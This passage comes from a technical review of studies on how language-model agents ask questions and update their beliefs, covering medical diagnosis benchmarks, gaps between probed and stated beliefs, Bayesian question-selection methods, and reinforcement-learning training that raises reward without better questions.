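ProteinWorld supplies a table of likelihoods, which is an important simplification because real patients don't come with one. Filbry and colleagues also used twenty questions about animals, where nobody knows the exact probability of a "yes" for each animal. The oracle in that game uses the model's own judgements of how well each answer fits each animal, so the test measures whether the model's beliefs are consistent with one another, not whether they are true. A model that was sure penguins could fly could get a perfect score if it ruled out penguins whenever the answer was that the animal can't fly. With reasoning,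 Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

### When the stated belief is not the one in use

Most of these methods take the agent's stated numbers as its belief, so a poor score could mean that the agent misunderstood the evidence, or that it understood and reported badly. The answers also depend on how the tester asks. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the models often gave contradictory probabilities, such as different ones for two descriptions of the same event. For most combinations of model and consistency rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell to about 10% when the questions were asked in a single conversation.

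Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information, such as a simplified form of poker. Just before each move, they recorded the model's internal activations and used a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the hidden fact from them. They also asked the model to state that fact.

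The probe was more accurate than the model's stated estimate in four of five settings. In the fifth, a word-guessing game, the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the activations. The probe might be solving the problem itself, since it was trained on hundreds of games with known answers. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training an equally simple predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. It came close to the probe's accuracy only when the hidden fact was the opponent's strategy, which can almost be worked out by counting past moves. So the models had done some of the inference internally, but their stated estimates did not reflect it. The comparison still favors the probe somewhat, because the probe was trained to turn activations into good estimates, while the model was not trained to state them.

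Early in a game, the internal beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and more faithfully than the stated ones. But the correlation between the actual and correct changes fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the simplest games and by the third turn in the others. In the simplest games, Llama's internal belief also began to change too little in response to new evidence. Short tests could miss this kind of decline, though MediQ and FloDial conversations are long enough for it to appear.

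Good beliefs didn't guarantee good moves either. In about 95% of the repeated two-action games, the model would have had a higher expected payoff if it had chosen the best move for the belief the probe found. Choosing the best move for its stated belief would also have helped. An agent can therefore gather the right evidence, draw the right conclusion and still choose badly, and neither a question score nor an update score would detect this. The gap between beliefs and moves is narrower in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

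## Where do recent models lose accuracy when they must ask for evidence?

Three studies from 2026 used large sets of medical cases to measure how much accuracy models lose when they have to find the evidence themselves. They compared each model's full-information score with its interactive score on the same cases. Unlike MediQ, they gave the model no list of options, so it had to think of the diagnosis as well as the questions.

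Every model in the three studies lost accuracy when it had to ask for evidence. The newest models tested were GPT-6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models available in December 2026, so they can't show how much accuracy those models lose.

### The same cases with and without asking

*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, on its own set of 468 cases, ROUNDS-Bench. About half the cases come from medical exams and the rest from hospital records and published case reports. The agent starts with the patient's age, sex and chief complaint, and may make one request per turn for up to ten turns. Qwen2.5-32B plays the patient and copies its answers word for word from the record. A request for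 the history of the illness or the physical examination returns that entire section, but the agent has to request each test separately. DeepSeek-V3 grades the diagnosis and doesn't accept one that only identifies the right family of diseases.

Zhan and colleagues report that average accuracy across the 15 models fell by 12.75 percentage points, from about 48% to 35%, which is a relative loss of about 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, lost the most, falling from 47.0% to 23.3%. Qwen3-14B, which is the same size, fell only from 57.7% to 45.1%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the distilled models learned to reason over a complete record but not to decide what to ask next.

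Models lost much more accuracy on Hx2Dx Arena, a test that Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hx2Dx*. It uses 1,000 cases of real patients that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published between 1992 and 2026. The agent reads one sentence with the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit, then has up to 50 turns to question the patient or request examinations and tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite plays the patient, giving short answers that don't go beyond the question. The same model looks up test results in the published case, including images such as X-rays, and reports a test as unavailable if the original doctors didn't perform it. It also grades the diagnosis, and counts a partly correct one, such as the right kind of disease without the exact cause, as a success.

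The seven models lost between 24.8 and 36.5 percentage points when they had to ask for evidence. GPT-6 Luna scored highest with full information, at 83.9%, but fell to 47.4% when it had to ask. GLM 5.3 Flash scored highest when it had to ask, at 54.4%, down from 79.7% with full information. If only exact diagnoses count, as in ROUNDS-Bench, even GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded in 36.6% of its conversations.

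Long, Bao and Wei (2026) report intermediate losses in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*. Their test, EviMed, has 1,000 cases from five sources and a simulated patient modelled on MediQ's. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 56.8% on average, and from 75% to 37% on rare diseases.

| | ROUNDS-Bench | EviMed | Hx2Dx Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
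| Turn limit | 10 | 16 | 50 |
| What one request returns | a whole section of the record, or one test | at most two facts from the patient, or test results | a short answer, or one result |
| Average score with all the evidence | 48.1% | 52.8% | 68.9% |
| Average score when asking | 35.3% | 33.0% | 37.4% |
| Average loss in points | 12.8 | 19.8 | 31.5 |

Accuracy falls more in studies where each request returns less information. A plausible explanation is that an agent that receives the whole history at once has fewer chances to miss something, but the studies also differ in their cases, models and scoring. Two models were tested on both ROUNDS-Bench and EviMed, and each scored similarly on the two benchmarks when given full information. Qwen2.5-32B lost 10 points on ROUNDS-Bench and 17 on EviMed, which fits the explanation, but Qwen2.5-7B lost about 14 on both.

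Poor questioning explains only part of the loss. A full record shows which tests the doctors chose, and that choice can be a clue. Ravenda and colleagues add that some results may point to the diagnosis on their own. An agent that has to ask for evidence gets neither kind of help until it requests the right test.

### Facts the agent never asked for

In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 181 cases that it had already diagnosed correctly from the full record, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain its failures. The agent started again from the opening description of each case and requested one fact at a time. After each request, in a new conversation, the same model read a plain list of the facts so far and gave a diagnosis. It was right in 18.8% of cases after one request and in 52.5% after twelve.

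In this design, the loss must come mainly from what the agent requested. The agent couldn't stop early, because it had to make every request. A long dialogue couldn't confuse it either, because the diagnosis came from a short list.

Only 58.7% of the first six requests produced a new fact, while 25.3% returned a fact the agent already had and 16.0% matched nothing in the record. A program matched requests to facts largely by the words they shared, so it may have caused some of the wasted requests. But clearer requests alone would not have improved accuracy, which was the same after three requests (31.7%) when the agent chose from a menu of 103 kinds of evidence instead of writing its own requests.

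To find out what the agent had missed, Ling showed the model all the facts in a case, without the diagnosis, and had it rank the most useful ones. The top three facts led to the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% when the agent made three requests. Those requests yielded only about two new facts on average, but this explains only part of the difference, because using the same number of ranked facts as the agent had obtained in each case still led to the right diagnosis 63.0% of the time.

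The ranking has an unfair advantage because the model saw every result before choosing. An agent can't know in advance that a sensible request for a chest X-ray may reveal normal lungs, so the gap overstates how much better an agent could do. A test in which Ling added one fact to an unsuccessful case gives better evidence that the missing facts mattered. Adding the highest-ranked missing fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another unseen fact from the same case. For the third-ranked fact, the advantage was only 10.3 points. On 59 shared cases, four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, did better with ranked facts than with their own requests, though for one of them the difference could be due to chance.

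Ravenda and colleagues also separated asking from diagnosing by removing the diagnosis from GLM 5.3 Flash's conversations and having the other six models continue from there.

| Model | Own questions | GLM 5.3 Flash's questions | All the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4% | 56.3% | 83.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 54.4% | 54.4% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5% | 52.2% | 74.7% |
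| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6% | 48.0% | 57.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 21.9% | 45.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.7% | 44.9% | 55.1% |

The three weakest models recovered about two-thirds of their loss, so their own questions had clearly hurt their accuracy. But the conversations also contained GLM's written readings of the medical images. A model that would have misread an X-ray was given the correct reading, and any resulting gain is counted as a benefit of better questions.

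GPT-6 Luna recovered only a quarter of its loss. GLM may never have obtained the decisive facts, or GPT-6 Luna may have been unable to make full use of them in a long conversation. Giving GPT-6 Luna the same facts in a short list, as Ling did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Agents can miss evidence even when they know the disease. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) told the agent the diagnosis at the start and gave it 15 turns to recover the findings in a published case report. Across 225 cases, the four models tested (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) recovered between 58% and 67% of the findings. They used only 10 to 12 of the 15 turns on average, and a quarter to a third of their requests were for something the report didn't contain.

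Wang and colleagues also ran a fixed checklist, with the same requests for every patient, on 16 of the cases. Kimi K2.5 recovered 21 percentage points more of the findings than the checklist did. GPT-4.1 mini recovered only 2 points more, which could be chance. But an agent that knows the diagnosis never has to ask a question that separates two diseases, so DiagTrace mainly measures how thorough the agent is.

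An agent can uncover more of the facts and still be less accurate. In EviMed, Llama-3.1-8B uncovered 53% of the facts on average and GPT-5 only 44%, but GPT-5 was right more than twice as often. EviMed's coverage measure gives every fact the same weight, as does the count of new facts in the 2026 version of MediQ.

### Poor timing, early stopping and unused answers

Models are less accurate on average when the best facts arrive late. Ling gave the model the six highest-ranked facts one at a time, first in their original order and then in reverse. Average accuracy over the six steps was 70.3% in the original order and 44.3% in reverse. The model has the same evidence by the last step in both cases, so the difference comes from the earlier steps. The order therefore matters for any agent that may stop early or run out of turns.

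Questions that distinguish between leading diagnoses can lower accuracy if the agent starts asking them too soon. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, ran an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 4,421 cases with up to 20 turns each. From a certain turn on, they showed the agent its leading diagnoses and told it to ask questions that would distinguish between them. Accuracy was 52.8% when this began at turn 10, but 34.7% when it began at turn 2. The simplest version of the agent, without this instruction, scored 47.1%. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which weak early guesses steer everything that follows. The result also shows a limit of information gain when the hypothesis set is open, because a question that perfectly divides the agent's current candidates is of little use if the true disease isn't among them.

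The studies disagree about early stopping. Zhan and colleagues attribute part of the loss to premature closure (diagnosing before the evidence is sufficient), but they don't report how often it happened. GPT-5-mini's results in EviMed fit their explanation. In the basic setup, it uncovered 40% of the facts and diagnosed 40.7% of cases correctly. When Long and colleagues had it finish the consultation first and then diagnose from a written summary, it uncovered 52% of the facts and diagnosed 51.0% of cases correctly. A more elaborate method, which checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and sends the agent back for more if it doesn't, raised accuracy only slightly, to 51.5%. The summary may have made the evidence easier to use, so the improvement can't be attributed to longer questioning alone.

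Sanghvi and colleagues found no such benefit. Their agent normally stopped once it was 95% confident. Making it use all 20 turns barely changed its accuracy, which went from 51.7% to 51.6%. It had already been using about 16 turns, so there were few extra turns that could have helped.

In Hx2Dx Arena, conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models they were slightly longer. Models may still have stopped too early on hard cases, which may need many more questions than easy ones. But GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns and lost the most accuracy, so its problem was what it asked and how it used the replies.

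Models also differ in how well they use the same evidence. When given GLM 5.3 Flash's conversations, the best and worst models were still 11.4 points apart. Long and colleagues found a much larger effect when they split the work between two models. The pair was right in 58.2% of cases when Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini made and checked the diagnosis, but in 27.1% when they swapped roles.

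The first pair also beat GPT-5-mini working alone, which scored 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, can apparently be a better interviewer than GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini guided its questions by identifying which evidence was still missing.

### Puzzles with a known stopping point

Experts may disagree about when the evidence in a medical case is sufficient. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 5,251 problems where logic determines when it is sufficient. Each problem has a hidden answer and a set of rules, and the agent has enough evidence when the rules and the known facts leave only one possible answer. Most of the problems come from logic, school mathematics, gene regulation and clinical guidelines.

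Suppose a fault could be A, B, C or D, all equally likely. One test is positive for A and B, and another is positive for A and C. Neither test alone identifies the fault, but the two together always do. Huang and colleagues call the two results a minimal sufficient set and write its size as k, which is 2 here. An agent that runs only one test and guesses between the two remaining faults will be right half the time.

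To avoid rewarding such guesses, they score final sufficiency, which is 1 if the facts the agent obtained leave only one possible answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the agent answers. For example, an agent that runs only one of the two tests and guesses the fault correctly gets 1 for accuracy but 0 for sufficiency.

The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models. In the logic problems, they almost always noticed that information was missing but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low over four times as often as too high. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to pick helped only a little. They could solve the problems once they had the facts, so weak reasoning doesn't explain these failures.

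In the logic problems, agents usually recovered from a wrong first question. Agents that first asked for a needed fact on the second turn ended up with sufficient information almost as often as those that asked for one on the first turn. For 12 of 14 models, the difference was within five percentage points. Order mattered more in the clinical guidelines, where one finding determines which test makes sense next. Agents that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even when they eventually got every fact they needed.

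Huang and colleagues also included the game Twenty Questions. The agent makes up its own questions in this game, so there is no fixed set of facts to check against. The researchers therefore scored each question by its expected information gain over the remaining candidates. People asked to choose the better of two questions agreed with this score in 76.5% of 200 pairs.

Models that asked more informative questions generally found the answer more often. But some models whose questions were about equally informative differed widely in accuracy, and stronger models did better than weaker ones when they all read the same finished conversation. For many models, uncertainty fell quickly at first and then levelled off. They could eliminate whole categories but had trouble telling the last few similar candidates apart.

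### When a phone agent should ask

Unlike a diagnostic agent, whose job is to ask questions, an agent that books a restaurant first has to notice that it needs to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone that deliberately leave out details. If the user wants to book their usual restaurant for tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in a log of past activity, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user.

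Only the user knows some of the details. Recall is the share of these details that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of the agent's requests that were for a new detail of this kind. Its other requests were for information that was in the log, irrelevant or already requested.

Claude Opus 5 did best overall, carrying out 91.6% of the required actions but getting everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. Its recall was 44%, compared with 11% to 26% for the other agents. The agents asked few questions, yet a quarter to two-fifths of their requests were unnecessary.

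Ning and colleagues read failed attempts by two of the agents and found two patterns. Sometimes the agent noticed that a detail was missing but made one up instead of asking. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then settled on a guess. Other times the agent never noticed the gap. One agent that had to book a round trip without being given dates kept the dates the app had filled in. Agents asked more than twice as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so a visible obstacle seems to prompt questions better than a missing detail does.

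The researchers then added a step before the task in which the agent had to look for missing details and ask about them.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 with the added step | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B with the added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

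Both agents completed more tasks but also asked more unnecessary questions. The recall and precision figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5's unnecessary questions rose from about 20 to about 130 over the 130 tasks. It completed 19 more tasks, with roughly six additional unnecessary questions for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong booking would cost the user.

### Does asking still lower accuracy?

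MediQ reported in 2024 that several models did worse when they could ask questions than when they had to answer from the opening facts. The medical comparisons above instead use accuracy with the full record as the baseline. A model can score 30 points below that baseline and still do much better than it would have without asking.

In most newer results on this question, models did better when they asked for more information. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy in Ling's cases nearly tripled between the first request and the twelfth. Claude Sonnet 5 completed more phone tasks when it asked more. In Marozzo and Liò's tests on forum threads, ordinary questioning raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by about five points.

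Only the last of these closely resembles MediQ's comparison, and it concerns technical faults rather than patients. Ling's agent had to ask, so its results can't show whether merely having the option to ask still lowers a model's accuracy. MediQ itself may no longer be a good test of this effect, because Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model already answers 60% to 70% of MediQ's questions correctly from the opening facts.

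Asking therefore probably no longer lowers accuracy for most current models, although none of these studies repeats MediQ's own comparison on a current model. Models still score lower when they must ask than when they have full information. In Hx2Dx Arena, the gap was between 25 and 37 points for the four models that reason before they answer.

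## Does an explicit probability model improve questioning?

An agent can ask poor questions even if its language model has the relevant knowledge. One remedy is to have the model propose questions and estimate how likely each reply is under each hypothesis, while a separate program updates the probability of each hypothesis and chooses the next question. The program adds no knowledge of the subject, so a rise in accuracy suggests that the model alone made errors because of poor question selection or belief tracking, not a lack of knowledge. However, these methods also call the model many more times, so extra computation could explain some of the gain.

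### Splitting the list of faults

Hu and colleagues built an early method of this kind, Uncertainty of Thoughts, and tested it on their FloDial guessing game. The agent starts with the full list of faults and treats them as equally likely. Each turn then has five steps:

1. The model reads the conversation and the faults still on the list, and proposes several questions.
2. For each question, the model sorts the faults into those that would produce a "yes" and those that would produce a "no".
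3. The model imagines each reply, proposes follow-up questions for the faults that would remain, and sorts those faults again. It looks up to three questions ahead.
4. A program rewards each question in this tree for splitting the faults evenly, adds up the rewards along each path and averages over the paths.
5. The agent asks the question with the highest average and, after the real reply, drops every fault that doesn't fit.

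The reward starts from information gain, which for a clean split equals the entropy of the reply. To see why, let s be the fault and o the reply. The total uncertainty about the two is the same whichever one the agent learns first:

H(s) + H(o | s) = H(o) + H(s | o)

H(s | o) is the average uncertainty about the fault after the reply. H(o | s) is the average uncertainty about the reply for someone who already knows the fault. Rearranging gives

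information gain = H(s) − H(s | o) = H(o) − H(o | s)

In a clean split the fault determines the reply, so H(o | s) is 0 and only H(o) remains.

Hu and colleagues found that the information gains were too close together to separate good questions from mediocre ones, so they divide the gain by 1 + |p − (1 − p)|/λ, where p is the probability of a "yes" and λ is a constant they choose. With λ = 1, the value of a question that splits the list 60/40 falls from 0.97 to 0.81, while that of an even split stays at 1.

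Looking ahead can show which question is better when two split the list equally well. Suppose eight faults remain and both questions divide them four and four. After the first question, the model can generate follow-ups that divide each group two and two, for a total of 2 bits of information. After the second, its follow-ups only separate one fault from the other three, for a total of about 1.81 bits. The program therefore scores the first question higher. But because it averages over all the follow-ups, it undervalues a question with one excellent follow-up and several poor ones.

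The table shows what the method did for GPT-4 on FloDial in 2024.

| How GPT-4 selected questions | Faults found | Average turns in successful calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 43.7% | 13.4 |
| Written reasoning first | 32.8% | 10.1 |
| Tree search with advice to halve the list | 60.3% | 8.2 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 67.3% | 7.8 |

The tree search didn't calculate entropy; GPT-4 judged the candidate questions itself, following a prompt that favoured questions that halve the list. This achieved most of the gain, so much of GPT-4's trouble was that it didn't look for even splits unless prompted to. The calculation still helped. When Hu and colleagues let the tree search use as many tokens as Uncertainty of Thoughts, it scored 86.7% on their two medical tests, while Uncertainty of Thoughts scored 92.5%.

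Across five models and five datasets, they report an average relative improvement of 38.1% over direct prompting. The average absolute gain in their results is about 11 percentage points.

The method's main weakness, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge, is that it rules out hypotheses completely on the basis of a single reply. The simulated customer's replies were inaccurate 7.1% of the time. If every inaccurate reply ruled out the true fault, that fault would have only a 55% chance of surviving eight questions. GPT-4 succeeded more often than that, which suggests that many of the errors were harmless.

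### Allowing for uncertain replies

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) keeps the term H(o | s), which is left out when questions are assumed to split the possibilities cleanly. In one example, the agent has to identify a celebrity. If it asks whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the reply has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but the entropy would still be 0.88 bits for someone who knew the person's identity, so the question gains only 0.01 bits of information. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. A method based only on the entropy of the reply would rate the two questions almost equally.

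To get the likelihoods, the program puts each candidate question to the model once for every hypothesis and reads the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. The hypothesis set is open, so the model also has to list the hypotheses, and it makes mistakes. After being told that the person was male and known for civil rights work, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The program therefore drops any hypothesis under which the model gives any earlier reply a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely.

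Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on the game of twenty questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things as targets. They also changed one part of the method at a time. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover all six models and all three sets of targets.

| Version | Hypotheses | Question selection | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | none listed | model | 30.3% |
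| Direct prompting with written reasoning | none listed | model | 39.5% |
| Information gain without the check | unchecked | program | 26.8% |
| Model picks from the candidates | checked | model | 38.6% |
| Entropy of the reply only | checked | program | 57.6% |
| Full BED-LLM | checked | program | 70.7% |

The full method beat direct prompting by about 40 percentage points, slightly more than the 37.4 points Choudhury and colleagues report. With checked hypotheses, success was 32 points higher when the program selected the question than when the model did. This is strong evidence that the models had the necessary knowledge but selected questions badly. Belief tracking also mattered, since calculating which question to ask did worse than direct prompting when the hypotheses included some that earlier replies had ruled out.

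The gains were smaller when the agent had to learn a simulated user's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions. In this task, choosing questions by the entropy of the reply was no better than direct prompting. A high-entropy reply is hard to predict, but it may be of little use for learning which films someone likes, as with a question about their favourite ice cream.

### Likelihoods from labels and imagined replies

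*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) asks the model for labels instead of reading its probabilities. For a patient with headaches, the model breaks the hidden state into a few dimensions, such as severity and the pattern of attacks, and lists possible values for each. It then writes a bank of questions and labels each possible answer as likely, neutral or unlikely for each value. A program converts the labels into probabilities and asks the question with the highest information gain. The patient replies in their own words, and the model labels how well the reply matches each of the prepared answers. If the questions seem unable to remove enough uncertainty in the remaining turns, the model adds a dimension and writes new questions.

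In one test, Echarghaoui and colleagues ran BALAR on the 140 CRAFT-MD cases from MediQ. With Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, BALAR answered 73.6% correctly. The better of the two comparison methods (simple prompting and MediQ's best system) scored about 56%, and the score with full information was 83.6%. The comparison somewhat favors BALAR because they chose its settings using results on the same cases. When they chose the settings on half the cases and tested on the other half, BALAR still beat the strongest comparison method in four of six combinations of model and dataset.

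A separate experiment on these cases changed only how the agent selected questions. Accuracy was 67.9% when the program chose them, 61.4% when the model did and 52.1% when they were chosen at random. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the program's lead over the model is uncertain. That lead is also much smaller than its 32-point lead in twenty questions.

In *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026), the model lists five possible diagnoses and states its confidence in each as a score. It then writes questions that could count against the leading diagnosis and in favour of a rival, plus one question meant to uncover diseases not on the list. For each question, it writes one new scored list assuming the reply is "yes" and another assuming "no". A program compares the entropy of these lists with that of the current one. After the real reply, it combines the new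 scores with the earlier belief.

The program weights the two imagined replies equally, however likely each one is, so the result isn't true information gain. Suppose the five diagnoses are equally likely. A question whose answer is yes for one of them gains 0.72 bits, and a question whose answer is yes for two gains 0.97. With equal weights, the scores become 1.32 and 1.03, so the worse question scores higher. MedClarify adds two other terms to the score, one of which favours questions whose possible answers point to different branches of medicine. These terms may sometimes offset the error, but they don't correct it.

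Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases without answer options. With Llama-3.3-70B, it was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than diagnosing from the opening description alone. But most of that gain came from asking questions at all, since MedClarify was only 5.7 points more accurate than the same model asking questions without the calculation. Its stated confidence improved more clearly, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 0.37 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

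### Probability models of preferences

The agents in the preference-estimation tests write down weights but not how sure they are of them. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) represents this uncertainty with 200 possible weight vectors, each with its own probability. When the user compares two options, the program raises the probability of the vectors that fit the answer and lowers that of the others, without eliminating any. Claude Opus 4.7 words the questions and interprets free-text replies.

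GUIDE selects questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the options. If all 200 vectors produce the same ranking, the agent has nothing useful left to ask, even if the weights differ. In tests with simulated investors choosing portfolios, GUIDE made better early recommendations than systems that relied on a language model alone. Mixing several types of question made its later recommendations less stable.

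A probability model also needs a starting belief. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, get one by asking a language model about trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. If the answer is 30 francs, each minute is worth half a franc. A program turns this value into a weight in a standard model of choice, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the person makes choices. The method doesn't select questions, so any advantage comes from the starting belief and the updates.

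The evidence comes from real people's choices in seven datasets, most of them surveys. Before seeing any of a new person's choices, the method predicted those choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformative starting belief did. It was also up to 18 points more accurate than the language model was when shown a person's past choices and asked to predict the next one, and it was never significantly less accurate. The language model evidently provided useful information about travel and shopping but was often worse than Bayes' rule at learning from the individual. Leaving out the person's characteristics made little difference on most datasets, so this information was mostly about the task. The starting belief was about as useful as survey data from 6 to 40 people, so it helps mainly when a service has few users.

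### What the calculation can't correct

Even with exact arithmetic, the results can be wrong if the language model's likelihoods are wrong. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for a plausible range around each trade-off, the ranges had to be widened about 16-fold to be useful, so the researchers set a fixed uncertainty by hand instead. BALAR can also become overconfident because it multiplies likelihoods across dimensions as if they were separate sources of evidence. For a yes/no question, if three dimensions describe much the same thing and each gives a reply a probability of 0.8, the combined probability of that reply is 0.98.

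BED-LLM can still eliminate the correct hypothesis. If 85% of patients with a disease have a certain symptom and the model estimates this correctly, a "no" to a question about the symptom has a probability of 0.15 under that disease. This is below the cutoff of 0.2, so the program drops the disease, even for patients who have it without the symptom. The likelihoods influence which question the agent asks, but all hypotheses that pass the cutoff keep equal weight, however well they fit the replies.

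A program also can't choose between hypotheses that nobody has listed. On FloDial, Uncertainty of Thoughts raised the five models' success rate by an average of 18 percentage points when they had the list of faults, but by only 9 when they didn't. In the experiment on question selection, BALAR's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 58.6% when it couldn't add dimensions during the conversation, a larger drop than when the model chose the questions.

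These methods require considerable computation. With Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM took about two and a half hours to play 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting. Extra computation alone doesn't explain BED-LLM's success, since the version without the check on hypotheses took over three hours and did much worse. BALAR needs 50 model calls to label ten questions on five dimensions before the conversation starts, although it can run them in parallel. MedClarify simulates about ten replies before each question.

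### Do stronger models still benefit?

Among the 2024 models, greater general ability didn't reduce the benefit of BED-LLM. GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B both gained about 40 percentage points. But none of the six models in that study was trained to reason at length before answering, and newer models with that training might gain less from it.

MedClarify offers a limited comparison on 129 cases from MediQ. The table shows accuracy when each model asked questions with and without the calculation.

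| Model | Without | With | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.2% | 46.1% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.3% | 41.1% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.1% | 50.4% | 2.3 |

GPT-5.1, the strongest of the three, gained least, but its gain was only three cases and could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gained more than Llama, so reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the benefit. BALAR's score on a set of puzzles rose from 52% to 71% when the reasoning model QwQ-32B replaced Qwen2.5-32B, but Echarghaoui and colleagues don't report QwQ-32B's score without BALAR, so these results don't show how much BALAR helps a reasoning model.

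The forum-thread agent that Marozzo and Liò tested with models from 2026 lets the model choose the questions and doesn't calculate information gain. Its search for contrary evidence contributed much more to its score than its numerical weights did. On the same cases, a tree search scored 61.5, while the model scored 67.3 by answering immediately. For these models, considering rival explanations and challenging them seems to matter more than numerical calculations.

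Newer models can also do more of the arithmetic themselves. In the protein tests by Filbry and colleagues, a reasoning model's updates matched Bayes' rule when the prompt supplied the probabilities. A separate program has less to correct in such a model's updates, but it still needs the model to supply the hypotheses and realistic likelihoods.

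## Why can training raise scores without improving the questions?

The programs in the previous section choose questions for a language model but leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to train the model, usually by reinforcement learning from an outcome reward. The agent holds thousands of practice conversations, and each earns a single number at the end, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A second network, the critic, predicts during the conversation how much reward is coming. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. Training makes what the agent wrote more likely where the advantage is positive and less likely where it is negative. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this, also limits how far the model can change in one step. The reward doesn't show which questions helped, so a useless question in a successful conversation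 can earn as much credit as the one that settled the diagnosis.

Zou and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on PE-G and MediQ, and scored the model's questions and belief updates separately during training. The reward rose on both tests, but the belief updates improved only a little, and the questions stayed the same or got worse. Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking.

On PE-G with three attributes, the trained agent's questions scored 0.05 on average. If this is the share of questions that involved a trade-off, the agent could learn from only one question in twenty. If it is an average of +1 and −1 labels, the agent could learn from about half. Either rate would be worse than picking films at random, which produces a trade-off about three-quarters of the time.

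### How each weakness hides the other

In the support call with four possible faults, a good question raised the success rate from 40% to 70%, but only if the agent used the reply. If the agent uses the reply in only one call in ten, a good question leads to the right fault 43% of the time and a useless one 40%, so the benefit of asking well shrinks from 30 points to 3. Because luck makes the reward vary widely between calls, detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many practice calls. Likewise, if the agent asks a good question in only one call in ten, careful updating raises its success rate only from 40% to 43%, so training does little to reinforce it.

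Guessing better from the opening complaint, by contrast, raises reward in every call. An agent that is weak at both asking and updating can therefore raise its reward fastest by getting better at guessing instead. When a stronger model took over the updating, good questions earned clearly more reward, which supports the first part of this explanation, that good questions earn little when updating is weak.

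Zou and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem about two quantities. I measures the agent's questions: it is the average rise, over a conversation, in the probability of the true answer if the agent's way of choosing questions were paired with perfect updating. C measures the updating: it adds up every rise in the agent's own probability for the true answer and ignores the falls. When both are small, one training step with step size η can raise them by at most about

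growth in I ≤ η · α · C

growth in C ≤ η · (β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

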